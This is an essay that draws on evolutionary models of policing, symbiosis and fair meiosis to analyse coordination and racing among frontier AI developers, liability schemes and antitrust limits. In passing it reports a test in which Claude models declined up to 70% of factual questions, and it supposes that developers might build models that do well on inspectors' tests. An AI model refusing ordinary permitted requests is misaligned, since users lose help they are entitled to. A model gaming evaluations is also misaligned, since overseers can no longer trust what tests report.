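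### How the complex cell locked its partners together

The complex cell arose roughly two billion years ago, when the bacterial ancestor of mitochondria came to live inside another kind of microbe, an archaeon. Once the bacterium passed from parent cell to daughter cell, which biologists call vertical transmission, it could leave more descendants mainly by helping its host reproduce. A symbiont (the smaller partner, living in or on a host) that can spread to unrelated hosts has less to lose by damaging its current one. West and colleagues report that, in a range of bacteria, the change from parasite to helpful partner has accompanied the loss of this ability to spread.

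Mitochondria inside a cell still compete even though they are transmitted vertically. A variant that copies itself faster but supplies less energy can take over the cell. If both parents contributed mitochondria, the variant could enter a new family line at every mating, as transposons do. Most animals and plants inherit mitochondria from only one parent, usually the mother, so a harmful variant stays in the lines it damages. Frank (1997), in *Models of symbiosis*, suggests that this rule may have evolved because one partner could dominate the other. Some biologists think conflict matters less and that inheritance from one parent persists because it helps selection remove harmful mutations of every kind.

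Genes also moved from the bacterium to its host. When a mitochondrion breaks down, pieces of its DNA sometimes end up in the nucleus. If the cell can make a protein from the nuclear copy and deliver it to the mitochondria, they can lose the original gene without harm. Human mitochondria now have only 37 genes and import nearly all of their proteins. Chance probably contributed to the gene loss, because small asexual populations of symbionts lose mildly useful genes at random, and the host may evolve to compensate for the loss. A mitochondrion can no longer live alone, and few complex cells can live without mitochondria, although some parasites of humans have lost theirs.

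These changes satisfy the two conditions that West and colleagues set for a major transition: members can no longer reproduce outside the group, and conflict within it is negligible. Many cooperative groups fail to meet at least one condition. Social aphids have little conflict, but their queens can breed without workers or soldiers. Human societies meet neither condition. Nor does the partnership between the bobtail squid and its glowing bacteria, since the squid can grow and reproduce without them.

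West and colleagues also give suppression a smaller role than Ågren and colleagues do. They point out that complex bodies and fully social insect colonies arose only from clones or from families with a single mother and father, where there was little competition to suppress. They suspect that vertical transmission of genetically identical symbionts had the same effect between species. Suppression tends to bring smaller returns as it becomes stricter, so selection will often favor an intermediate level. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* responds that clones had little competition to suppress, but that insect families had serious conflicts from the start, for example over who would replace the founding queen.

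The dispute matters less for AI governance than for biology, because governance doesn't require the AI industry to become an organism. Cooperation like that between the squid and its bacteria would be enough, and West and colleagues accept that sanctions can produce such cooperation between unrelated partners.

### Structure imposed from outside

Ecological scaffolding, in which the environment makes groups compete before they have their own way to suppress selection among their members, can work with unrelated partners as well as relatives.

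*Ecological scaffolding and the evolution of individuality* (Black, Bourrat and Rainey, 2019) simulates how the timing of dispersal affects cells' growth rate. One cell founds each patch, and its descendants multiply, sometimes mutating to grow faster or slower, until they use up the food and begin to die. At dispersal, the patches with the most living cells send out the most founders.

At the simulations' starting growth rate, the number of cells in a patch peaks after 16.5 units of time. When cells dispersed after 10 units, while they were still multiplying, faster growth evolved. When they dispersed after 30 units, the fastest growers had exhausted their food and were dying off, and slower growth evolved over 200 rounds. Fast growers still beat slow ones in any patch that contained both. Starting each patch from a single founder is therefore as important as the timing, because it lets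 slow growers start without faster rivals.

Rainey describes an experiment in which Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of two partners, red and green fluorescent bacteria that were otherwise genetically identical. Every 48 hours they used 30 of the communities to start the next 60 and discarded the rest. When they picked the 30 at random, the green bacteria, which grow slightly faster, had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they picked the communities closest to an even mix, which look yellow, mixed communities survived. The bacteria had no way of restraining the green type, so the mix depended entirely on the experimenters' selection.

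For AI developers, the time between dispersals corresponds roughly to how long investors and large customers wait before deciding whom to back. If they judge by each new release, the fastest developers win. A government that chose among groups of companies by their safety records would therefore need long contracts, perhaps of ten years, to reward anything like slow growth. But each group would still contain faster and slower companies, whereas a patch in the model begins with one cell.

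*Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Doulcier, Takacs and colleagues, 2024) examines when a trait that evolved on an ecological scaffold can persist after the scaffold is removed. In the model, a particle either duplicates or leaves for an empty patch. If each particle has a fixed tendency to duplicate, that tendency evolves with the amount of food in a patch, and removing the scaffold reverses the change.

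The result is different if particles respond to their neighbours. In small patches, with 20 units of food, selection favours perfect coordination, in which a particle duplicates when it is alone and leaves when others are present. In large patches, with 100 units, perfect coordination is also stable, but a population cannot reach it from an uncoordinated start because half-coordinated particles do worse than either extreme. A period in small patches takes the population past this intermediate stage. If the period is long enough, coordination persists after the patches return to their old size; otherwise, the population may revert. The effect tends to disappear when groups contain more than a handful of particles.

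There are at least only a few frontier developers. A temporary rule could change their behaviour permanently if no company gained by abandoning the new practice once all of them had adopted it. A common format for reporting dangerous capabilities might meet this test, because a company that dropped it would have to explain why to every customer who had come to expect it. Delaying a profitable release almost certainly would not. Rainey has similar doubts about groups of people in general. He thinks individuals would gain so much by defecting from costly norms that outside rules would have to continue indefinitely, and he finds it hard to see what would sustain those rules.

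### A host that domesticates its partners

The outside structure can also be a partner. *Repression of competition and the evolution of cooperation* (Frank, 2003) presents a domestication model in which a powerful host has a population of symbionts that compete with one another to reach the next host. Their competition drains the host's resources, and the host can respond in two ways.

A host can block its symbionts' harmful behaviour directly. For instance, symbionts may disrupt a host's development by moving towards the sites from which they pass to its offspring. A host that stops them develops better straight away, so selection favours the ability to do so. The symbionts may later evolve to put less effort into evading control and more into helping the host.

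Alternatively, the host can let symbionts compete but remove the benefit of competing, for instance by randomising which symbionts it passes on. Competitive traits should then dwindle over many generations. But the host that randomises bears a burden with no immediate benefit, and by the time the symbionts have changed, other hosts may have acquired them without bearing that burden. Frank concludes that this kind of control spreads only if groups of hosts compete strongly enough, over a period long enough for the symbionts to evolve. Related hosts that share their symbionts could form such groups. An earlier model, in *Host-symbiont conflict over the mixing of symbiotic lineages* (Frank, 1996), has the same difficulty. Keeping different symbiont lineages apart would often benefit the whole host population, but a gene for doing so spreads only if it is directly associated with less harm to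 its bearer.

Leaf-cutter ants may have avoided the problem by accident. They weed foreign fungus out of their gardens, which benefits the ants immediately because incompatible strains reduce the harvest. According to West and colleagues, the weeding also aligns the interests of the ants and their fungus over evolutionary time, although it did not evolve for that reason.

A government is the obvious host for AI developers. If it stops a company from releasing a model that would help criminals attack the country's hospitals, the country benefits at once. Rules that equalise what developers can gain from racing take longer to produce a benefit, and the ministers who accept slower growth to introduce them may be out of office before companies change their habits. Other countries might share the benefit without giving up any growth. A government will probably find such rules easier to defend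 if they also bring some benefit in the first year or two, as the ants' weeding does.

The model also assumes that the host is much stronger than its symbionts. A cloud company that rents computing power to a laboratory looks like such a host, but it has limited power to discipline a laboratory that provides a large part of its income.

### Which kind do AI developers resemble?

Frontier developers fit neither of Queller's types. They lack the kinship of fraternal partners, so one company's success does not ordinarily advance another's interests. They also do much the same work, whereas egalitarian partners, such as those in the complex cell, have complementary abilities. A cell whose mitochondria failed would die, but if one developer closed, its customers could move to a rival, which would be better off.

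Relatedness matters in evolution because the individual that receives help is likely to carry the same gene for helping. By analogy, two AI developers would be related in the relevant sense if a company that holds back could expect the rival that benefits to hold back too. Most frontier models build on the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, but sharing a design gives a company no reason to expect this. Shared convictions about safety might. Researchers often move between companies and can carry such convictions with them, although Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and went on to build a direct competitor.

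In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The promise resembles a worker bee's sacrifice, and its conditions are close to a requirement of kinship. However, each company can decide for itself whether a rival qualifies, and a company about to lose a race has a strong motive to decide that the rival does not.

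The AI supply chain contains complementary partners. Nvidia designs chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, cloud firms run them in data centres, and laboratories train models on them. These companies depend on one another, much as unrelated partners do in an egalitarian transition. But this does not make competing laboratories depend on one another. Nvidia sells to many of them, so it is closer to a symbiont that can move between hosts. It does not need any particular laboratory to succeed, and it sells more chips when all of them are racing.

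An exclusive partnership would align a supplier's interests with those of one laboratory, but the pair would compete with other pairs. Many actual relationships combine cooperation and competition. Google, for example, sells computing power to Anthropic and owns part of it, but also trains the rival Gemini models.

### Ways to tie developers' fates together

If neither descent nor complementary work gives developers a common fate, contracts and laws would have to create one. The best existing example of joint liability is probably the Price-Anderson Act, which covers American nuclear power. Each plant carries its own insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, the operators of all the country's large reactors must contribute, with a cap of more than $150 million per reactor. Every operator therefore has a financial interest in the safety of plants it does not own.

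The order of payment matters because sharing losses equally weakens each developer's incentive to be careful. Suppose an AI accident would cost $10 billion and five developers share all such losses equally. A developer whose haste raises the chance of an accident by ten percentage points adds $1 billion to the expected loss but pays only $200 million of it. If haste earns the company $500 million, it will hurry, but it would not if it bore the whole loss. A better scheme would charge the responsible company first, for as much as it can pay, and its rivals only for the remainder. This would largely preserve the company's own incentive to be careful and still give its rivals a reason to watch it. No liability scheme deters an accident that would leave no one to collect. Nuclear operators are also an imperfect model for AI developers, because many serve separate regions and they have never expected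 one winner to take the whole market.

Shared equity works more like kinship. If a company's owners also hold a fraction *s* of its rivals, they gain from restraint whenever

*sB* > *C*,

where *C* is what restraint costs their own company and *B* is what the rivals gain from it. With *s* at 20%, a delay that costs $10 million is worth it to the owners only if it benefits the rivals by more than $50 million. Actual holdings can be much smaller. In November 2025 Microsoft, which then held about 27% of OpenAI, announced that it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, but this was only a small percentage of Anthropic's value. An investor with stakes in two developers may also have no power to slow either of them. Larger holdings would align interests better, and would equally align them on raising prices, which is why competition authorities dislike them.

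Joint projects have worked when the partners chose something that none of them sold. In 1987, 14 American chip companies founded Sematech, and the Defense Department provided about half of its money. The companies worked together mainly on manufacturing methods and on the equipment they all bought from suppliers, and they kept competing on chips. The closest equivalent among frontier AI developers is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The Forum and several philanthropic funders set up a fund of just over $10 million for safety research, a tiny fraction of what the Forum's members spend on training.

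A project like Sematech makes its members more efficient but doesn't change what they can gain by racing each other. To change that, AI developers would have to train their most capable models together, or at least agree to share access to whichever model came first. They would also need a rule about leaving, because a company could learn what it needed from the joint project and then withdraw to finish the work alone. Mitochondria remain in the partnership largely because they can't survive outside the cell. The rule could make departing members forfeit their shares and their access to the joint model, but their researchers would still keep what they had learned.

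## Mutual policing among competitors

Without a law or contract that ties developers' fates together, developers may be the only available enforcers and would have to police one another. *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups* (Frank, 1995) presents a model in which policing spreads most readily in groups of low relatedness, where self-restraint is weakest, even though close relatives might seem the likeliest to police one another.

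### Competition without policing

Frank (1996), in *Policing and group cohesion when resources vary*, explains the model in more detail. Write *z* for how hard an individual competes and *z̄* for the average in its group, itself included. The individual's fitness is

*w* = (*z*/*z̄*)(1 − *z̄*).

The first factor is the individual's share of the group's resources. The second is how much there is to share, which falls as the members compete harder. Herders on a common pasture are the standard example. Whoever grazes more animals gets more of the grass, but overgrazing leaves less for everyone. For AI developers, *z* could stand for how much safety work a company skips to release sooner, and 1 − *z̄* for the size of the market, which accidents and public distrust can shrink.

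Multiplying out gives *w* = *z*/*z̄* − *z*. Suppose everyone competes at level *z*\* and one individual competes slightly harder. Each extra unit of *z* costs it one unit through the last term. The extra unit also raises the group's average by *r*, the individual's relatedness to its group, so its share grows by only (1 − *r*)/*z*\*. Competing harder pays as long as that gain is greater than 1. Competitiveness therefore settles at

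*z*\* = 1 − *r*,

and fitness, which is 1 − *z*\*, settles at *r*.

In a group of *N* unrelated members, *r* is 1/*N* because each member contributes that fraction of the group's average. Members of a clone (*r* = 1) do not compete and have a fitness of 1. In a large group of unrelated members, *r* is close to zero and competition destroys nearly everything the members are competing for.

### When policing spreads

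Now let each individual contribute an amount *a* to policing, at a cost of *c* per unit, and write *ā* for the group's average contribution. Fitness becomes

*w* = [*ā* − *ca* + (1 − *ā*)*z*/*z̄*] × [1 − (1 − *ā*)*z̄*].

Policing takes a fraction *ā* of the group's resources out of competition. The members divide that fraction evenly and compete for the rest as before. Only the unpoliced part of their competition harms the group, so *z̄* in the second bracket is now multiplied by 1 − *ā*.

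Suppose nobody polices, and then a rare individual starts to, by a small amount *a*. It competes at the usual level, 1 − *r*, so it gets an ordinary share of the resources, less the cost *ca*. The average level of policing in its group is *ra*. Its fitness is

*w* = (1 − *ca*)[1 − (1 − *ra*)(1 − *r*)] = *r*(1 − *ca*)[1 + (1 − *r*)*a*].

Everyone else has a fitness of *r*. For small *a*, the individual that polices does better if 1 − *r* is greater than *c*, which is the same as

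*r* < 1 − *c*.

Low relatedness favors policing because fitness is low without it. An individual that polices improves its group's output by *r*(1 − *r*)*a*, which is small when *r* is small. But fitness without policing is only *r*, so the proportional improvement is (1 − *r*)*a*, which is largest among strangers. Relatives already restrain themselves, which leaves less for policing to improve. In the model, policing also uses up a percentage of fitness, so it takes away less when fitness is low. Similarly, a company that the race has nearly ruined loses little by giving up 30% of what remains.

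### Five developers

For five unrelated developers, *r* is 0.2. Without policing, each has a competitiveness of 0.8 and a fitness of 0.2, a fifth of what it would be if nobody raced. If *c* is 0.3, policing spreads, because 0.2 is well below 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Selection then increases policing until it is complete, and fitness reaches 0.7.

The developers do not become less competitive. As policing approaches completeness, *z* approaches

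(1 − *r*)/[*r*(1 − *c*)] = 0.8/0.14 ≈ 5.7,

about seven times its original level. Policing blocks most competitive effort, so an individual has to put in more to gain the same advantage, and Frank suggests thinking of the blocked part as effort spent on avoiding the police. Companies might spend it on lawyers, lobbyists and models that do well on the inspectors' tests. Partial policing is therefore disappointing. If the developers policed half of their competition, *z* would rise to 1.4, the unpoliced half would still be 0.7, and fitness would go up only from 0.20 to 0.25.

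Frank compares these individuals to deep-sea fish, whose high internal pressure is harmless at depth but makes them explode at the surface. Without policing, a competitiveness of 5.7 would give the group a negative output. Similarly, an industry that suddenly lost its policing might be worse off than one that never had any, because its members would have become very good at evading restraint.

So far competing has been free. Frank's extended model charges each individual *d* for every unit of *z*, whether or not the effort succeeds. Solving it for the five developers, with *c* still at 0.3, gives the last two rows of this table:

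| | Policing | Competitiveness | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policing | 0 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| Half policing, competing free | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.25 |
| Full policing, competing free | 1 | 5.7 | 0.70 |
| Competing costs 0.1 per unit | 0.58 | 1.1 | 0.38 |
| Competing costs 0.3 per unit | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.26 |

(The extended model also combines the costs slightly differently. With free competition it would give a competitiveness of 4 instead of 5.7, still with full policing.)

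A cost of competing reduces competitiveness, but it also reduces policing, because members gain less from suppressing competition that is already milder. In this example, the developers end up worse off than when competing has no cost. A tax on computing power, for instance, might slow the race but also make companies less willing to police one another. The model somewhat overstates the harm of such a tax, because it treats the cost as pure waste, whereas a government could spend the revenue.

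### What unequal resources predict

Individuals also differ in strength. Frank gives each one its own level of resources, averaging 1, and lets it adjust its policing and competing accordingly. As long as the differences are not too large, everyone competes equally hard and ends up with the same fitness, because the stronger members put their whole surplus into policing. A member with 0.075 more resources than the average can add 0.075/*c* units of policing, or 0.75 units if *c* is 0.1. In Frank's example, half the group is 7.5% above the average and half is 7.5% below, so the strong contribute double the average amount of policing and the weak contribute none.

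The obvious prediction is that the largest AI developers will do most of the industry's policing, while smaller ones benefit without contributing. The Frontier Model Forum, whose founders include some of the largest developers, fits this prediction, but so would almost any industry body. Frontier developers also differ in resources by far more than 7.5%. When differences are that large, Frank expects members below some resource cut-off to contribute nothing, but he has no formal proof of this.

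The claim that the strong gain no advantage from being in charge is the part of the prediction least likely to hold. In the model, policing restrains everyone equally, and members divide the policed resources evenly. A company with half of a five-company market has no reason to fund a system that would leave it with a fifth. It might well fund a system that restrains its rivals more than itself, which is a form of capture.

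### How well the model holds up

Brandvain and Wade (2007), in *The evolution of competition and policing*, rebuilt the model with explicit genes, in families of full siblings (*r* = 1/2) and half siblings (*r* = 1/4). They confirmed Frank's threshold, finding that rare policing spreads if *c* is below 1/2 among full siblings and below 3/4 among half siblings. But they disagree with Frank about the reason, arguing that low relatedness leads to more policing only because it first leads to more competition. At any fixed level of competition, selection usually favours policing more strongly among full siblings, since more of the benefit goes to other carriers of the policing gene. For AI developers, this suggests that shared convictions about safety would help, because companies that had them would police one another more readily than companies without them in an equally intense race.

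The genetic model also makes full policing look much less certain. Both traits have to change through a series of mutations in the right order, and Brandvain and Wade estimate that the number of generations this takes is on the order of the inverse square of the mutation rate, or roughly ten billion generations at a rate of one in 100,000. A population can also settle at any of many stable mixtures of police and "civilians", who benefit from the reduced competition without doing any of the policing. Companies can adopt a policy quickly, so the slowness hardly matters for them, but the mixtures are still relevant because an industry could remain partly policed for a long time with nothing pushing it towards full policing. In the model, the fiercest competitors are also as likely as anyone else to be police, so membership of a policing body would not be evidence of restraint.

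A more serious challenge comes from El Mouden, West and Gardner (2010), in *The enforcement of cooperation by policing*. They question the assumption that policing costs an individual less when selfishness has already lowered its fitness. When they drop it, selection favours policing only at intermediate relatedness. A simple version of the change shows why. If policing costs a fixed amount *ca*, instead of a percentage of fitness, it spreads only when the absolute gain is larger, which requires

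*r*(1 − *r*) > *c*.

The left side is zero both for clones and for complete strangers. For five developers it is 0.16, so the policing that spread easily at a cost of 0.3 would not spread here. For 20 developers the limit is below 0.05. Which version fits companies better depends on the type of expense. Giving up a share of revenue is a percentage cost, while a team of inspectors costs about the same in good years and bad. Most policing expenses are probably fixed, like the inspectors, so the lower limit seems the safer guide.

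El Mouden and colleagues also found that full policing does not evolve if policing cannot repair all the damage that selfishness does to the group. Policing also does worse in large groups, and when relatives compete mainly with one another, because an individual that helps the group then also helps its closest competitors. Developers have a similar problem if they want to lead the field, because an improvement that benefits all five equally brings none of them closer to first place. But once policing is established, it persists under conditions in which it could not have started. A government might therefore need to pay to set up an industry's policing but not to run it.

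### Policing others without obeying

In Frank's model, policing works equally well on everyone, including the individuals that contribute to it. Kentzoglanakis, García López and colleagues (2013), in *The Evolution of Collective Restraint*, treat obedience to policing as a separate trait. They simulated plasmids, small rings of DNA in bacteria that copy themselves independently of the chromosome. A moderate number of copies can benefit the bacterium, for instance through antibiotic resistance, but too many slow its growth and can kill it. Many plasmids produce an inhibitor that slows the copying of every plasmid in the cell. Each simulated plasmid has a basic copying rate (its selfishness), a rate of producing the inhibitor (its policing) and a sensitivity to the inhibitor (its obedience).

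A plasmid can therefore cheat by producing plenty of inhibitor and ignoring it, which slows its neighbours' copying but not its own. Policing and obedience still evolved in the simulations, which started with neither, and cells with well-controlled plasmids grew faster than others. Controlled plasmids won every competition against plasmids that ignored the inhibitor. When making the inhibitor was a greater burden, plasmids produced less of it but became slightly more obedient.

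This is because these plasmids pass only from a bacterium to its daughter cells. Plasmids in the same cell are close to identical, so a lineage of cheats soon shares its cell only with other cheats, and that cell grows badly. Selection among industries doesn't reliably punish cheating in the same way, so a developer can campaign for strict testing and exempt its own most important release. Anyone assessing an industry body should therefore check separately how much its members contribute and whether they change their plans when the findings go against them.

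### A test on Swiss cantons

*A Test of Evolutionary Policing Theory with Data from Human Societies* (Kümmerli, 2011) compares crime and police spending in Switzerland's 26 cantons, which run their own police forces under the same federal criminal code. In place of relatedness, it uses an index of similarity that is higher in cantons with fewer inhabitants and a smaller share of foreigners. Consistent with the theory, the more similar cantons spent less per person on policing in 2009 (a correlation of −0.54) and had less crime even after controlling for that spending (−0.81).

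It is harder to tell whether policing reduces crime, because cantons with a lot of crime also hire more police. In any single year, cantons that spent more on police also had more crime. Kümmerli therefore looked at changes between 2005 and 2007. Crime fell on average in the 16 cantons that raised spending and rose in the six that cut it, although the difference was only just significant in a one-sided test.

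These results only weakly support Frank's model. The index mostly separates cities from countryside, and cities have more crime for many reasons, including the number of visitors. Taxpayers must also fund a canton's police, so the study provides little evidence on whether competitors would volunteer to police one another.

### What developers can observe about one another

Frontier developers have at least one channel for telling one another about dangers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a voluntary information-sharing agreement that the Forum's members signed in March 2025. The six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI and the Chinese developers are not members.

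The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards;
- threats, such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model;
- "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help make biological weapons or to act autonomously.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have exchanged vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks, and that the Forum plans to try sharing with outside developers.

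This is useful, but little of it is policing. A member learns what the others choose to reveal, and the categories do not include how long a rival tested a model or which tests it skipped. The agreement also limits recipients to nine uses of the information, such as improving their own safeguards and evaluations, and none of them is judging or penalising the member that supplied it. The Forum has a sensible reason for such limits, since companies share less if they fear that sharing will expose them to penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. But the same reasoning makes it hard to turn the channel into an enforcement system later, because members would probably stop making honest disclosures once one of them had suffered for it.

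The clearest case of enforcement through the Forum concerns outsiders. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), the three companies use the Forum to detect Chinese competitors that collect the outputs of American models to improve their own, in violation of the terms of service. Each member gains directly from stopping this, which gives them a clear reason to cooperate, but this cooperation does not reduce what they can gain by racing each other.

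Mutual evaluations come closer to Frank's idea. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy. Each company had the motive and the expertise to find faults that the other might have missed or played down.

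However, the tests covered models that were already on the market, so they could not have delayed a release. They also depended on each company's permission. To police a race, rivals would need access to unreleased models, and few companies would hand their next product to a competitor's engineers. Joint work may have gone further since then. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that by mid-September OpenAI had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks.

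### What they can punish

The Forum's account of its agreement describes no power to inspect or sanction members. Developers can still punish one another individually, by publishing a rival's bad test results, complaining to a regulator or refusing to do business. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, citing violations of its terms of service, but said it would keep access open for safety tests. The dispute was about commercial terms, but a developer could use the same sanction against a reckless rival.

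Punishment of this kind usually costs the punisher something now and helps the group only later, if at all. Frank has a separate model for this case, with two periods. Members act cooperatively or selfishly in the first period, and the cooperators can pay to expel selfish members before the second. Write *q* for the fraction of fitness that cooperating costs, and *K* for the weight of the second period relative to the first. Policing then spreads from rarity if

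*c* < *K*(*q* − *r*)/(1 − *q*).

For five developers with *q* = 0.4 and two equally important periods, *c* must be below a third. If the second period is only a tenth as important as the first, the limit falls to about 0.03. Developers that expect the next release to decide the race are in the second situation, so they have little reason to expel anyone.

Expulsion also has to be a serious penalty. A company that left the Forum would lose access to its rivals' lists of jailbreaks, but that inconvenience is small compared with the value of reaching the market first. Losing its supply of computing power would matter far more. Some Forum members are large cloud providers and could cut off that supply, but doing so jointly would raise legal problems.

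### The limits that antitrust law sets

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company acting alone may generally choose whom it deals with, but if several rivals agree to cut off another company, a court may treat the agreement as an illegal boycott. An agreement to release products more slowly looks much like an agreement to limit output.

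Public support for a rival's safety proposal can be enough to prompt an antitrust suit. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing down. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis responded favourably in public that day. Within a week, four paying users of the companies' chatbots had sued, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They argue that the four companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, which makes subscriptions worth less. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. The filing is not evidence that the claims have merit, but executives who read it may hesitate before they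 endorse a rival's safety proposal.

Amodei's essay had anticipated the difficulty and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and antitrust exemptions at once (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Some critics of the industry agree. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

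Frank's result on unequal resources gives their suspicion some support. If the strongest members take over policing, an exemption would also give them legal protection. But under the model, honest competitors have the same motive to request an exemption, so the request alone does not show whether a company is honest.

Antitrust specialists mostly want something short of an exemption. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the most common view among panelists was that existing law can handle genuine safety cooperation but that guidance from the agencies would help. The Justice Department, for example, can issue a business review letter telling companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. One respondent suggested a standard-setting organisation, while another warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. The lawyer Evan Miller,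 in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise thinks companies already have more room to coordinate than the argument over a waiver suggests.

The hardest legal problem is whether safety can count in an agreement's favour at all. One of the Chamber's experts cites a 1978 case in which the National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, holding that courts must ask how a restraint affects competition and may not decide that competition itself is bad for the public. An agreement to share jailbreaks easily passes this test because it leaves companies free to compete on everything they sell, but an agreement to delay a profitable model may fail it no matter how dangerous the model is.

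American law therefore tolerates the mildest forms of mutual policing but creates legal risk for those that would change what developers gain by racing. Agency guidance could somewhat expand what developers can safely do, for example by confirming that rivals may test each other's unreleased models if the testers keep the results from their own product teams. It could not authorise agreements that the courts would strike down, because private plaintiffs can sue even if the agencies approve.

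Outside auditors avoid part of the problem because they can inspect a company's plans without passing them to its competitors. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI accepted this approach in September 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). The accord's commitments centre on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes them as voluntary, so a developer that dislikes an auditor's findings can still release its model.

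## Fair meiosis and rules that remove the gain from racing

Rivals and auditors can usually act only after a company has started to cut corners. Fair meiosis works before cheating starts, by removing what a gene could gain from it.

Most cells in an animal carry two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent. In meiosis, a cell duplicates its chromosomes, lines up the matching pairs, swaps stretches between them and divides twice, so that four cells each receive a single set. In males all four become sperm, and each of two paired gene copies ends up in two of them. Because neither copy can get into more sperm than the other, a copy can leave more descendants only if the whole animal has more offspring. Frank credits the biologist Egbert Leigh with first explaining fair meiosis this way, in 1971, and thinks it may have been the first biological problem that anyone understood as repression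 of competition.

Policing leaves some reward for cheating. Honeybee workers eat another worker's eggs only after she has laid them, and they miss a few. In Frank's policing model, members compete harder because of the competition that policing fails to suppress. A fair draw does not reward such effort and needs no policing, as long as nobody can rig it.

### How drive breaks the draw

Meiotic drive biases which of a parent's two chromosome copies reaches the offspring. One of the best-measured cases is Segregation Distorter (SD), a group of neighbouring genes on the second chromosome of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. Under fair meiosis, a male with one SD chromosome and one ordinary one would pass SD to half his offspring. Laurence Sandler, Yuichiro Hiraizumi and Iris Sandler reported in 1959 that such males passed it to nearly all their offspring, and later crosses have typically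 given rates of 95% or more.

The two chromosomes separate normally in these males. SD acts afterwards, by preventing most of the sperm that carry the ordinary chromosome from maturing.

Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, give a condition for when a driving gene spreads. Suppose it enters a fraction (1 + *t*)/2 of the offspring, so that *t* = 0 is a fair draw, and that carriers have a fraction *c* fewer offspring. The gene spreads from rarity if

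*c* < *t*(1 − *c*).

The left side is what the gene loses because its carriers have fewer offspring, and the right side is what it gains from drive. At SD's rate of 95%, *t* is 0.9, and a gene that drove in both sexes could spread even if its carriers had up to 47% fewer offspring. SD drives only in males, which lowers the limit to about 31%.

### The parliament of genes

Leigh argued that such genes have not ruined every genome because most other genes benefit from disabling them. A gene close to SD on the same chromosome usually travels with it and shares the gain. A gene on another chromosome gets into half of the working sperm whether SD is there or not, so it shares only in the damage to fertility. It therefore benefits if it mutates in a way that disables SD. Leigh compared the genome to a parliament, in which members pursue their own interests but combine against any member whose actions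 hurt the rest. In 1977 he called the few genes that gain from a distortion a cabal and the many that lose from it the commonwealth.

The word "parliament" is slightly misleading because the genes do not have to coordinate. Each suppressor spreads because its own carriers leave more offspring.

Scott and West modelled when this works. They studied "trait distorters", which gain by changing a trait of the organism, as when a gene on the X chromosome makes its carrier produce mostly daughters. (They exclude SD, which gains by destroying rival sperm, so their results apply to it only loosely.) Write *k* for the strength of the distortion. The harm to the organism, *c*ₜ(*k*), rises with *k*, while a suppressor has a constant cost, *c*ₛ. The suppressor spreads if

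*c*ₛ < *c*ₜ(*k*).

In one example, suppression reduces the number of offspring by 15%, and the threshold is a *k* of about 0.3. A distorter just below the threshold is passed to 63% of the offspring of a carrier with one copy, and no suppressor spreads. Above the threshold, a suppressor spreads and the distorter disappears, with strong distorters disappearing sooner. Unsuppressed distorters also tend to evolve to be stronger, which can carry them over the threshold.

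New distorters keep arising, so the size of the cabal matters too. If it makes up a fraction *θ* of the genome, the average distortion over time is roughly

*kθρ*ᴅ / [(1 − *θ*)*ρ*ₛ],

where *ρ*ᴅ and *ρ*ₛ are the rates per gene at which distorters and suppressors arise. In women, the genes that would gain from more daughters are about 4% of the total. With equal rates, the average distortion is then about 4% of its full strength. With a cabal of half the genome it would equal the full strength. A larger genome or a higher mutation rate makes no difference in this formula, because it speeds up both sides equally.

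Suppression fails in the model when it does more harm than it prevents. It comes too late to prevent much distortion when suppressors rarely arise, or when a large cabal keeps producing sophisticated distorters that each need a dedicated suppressor.

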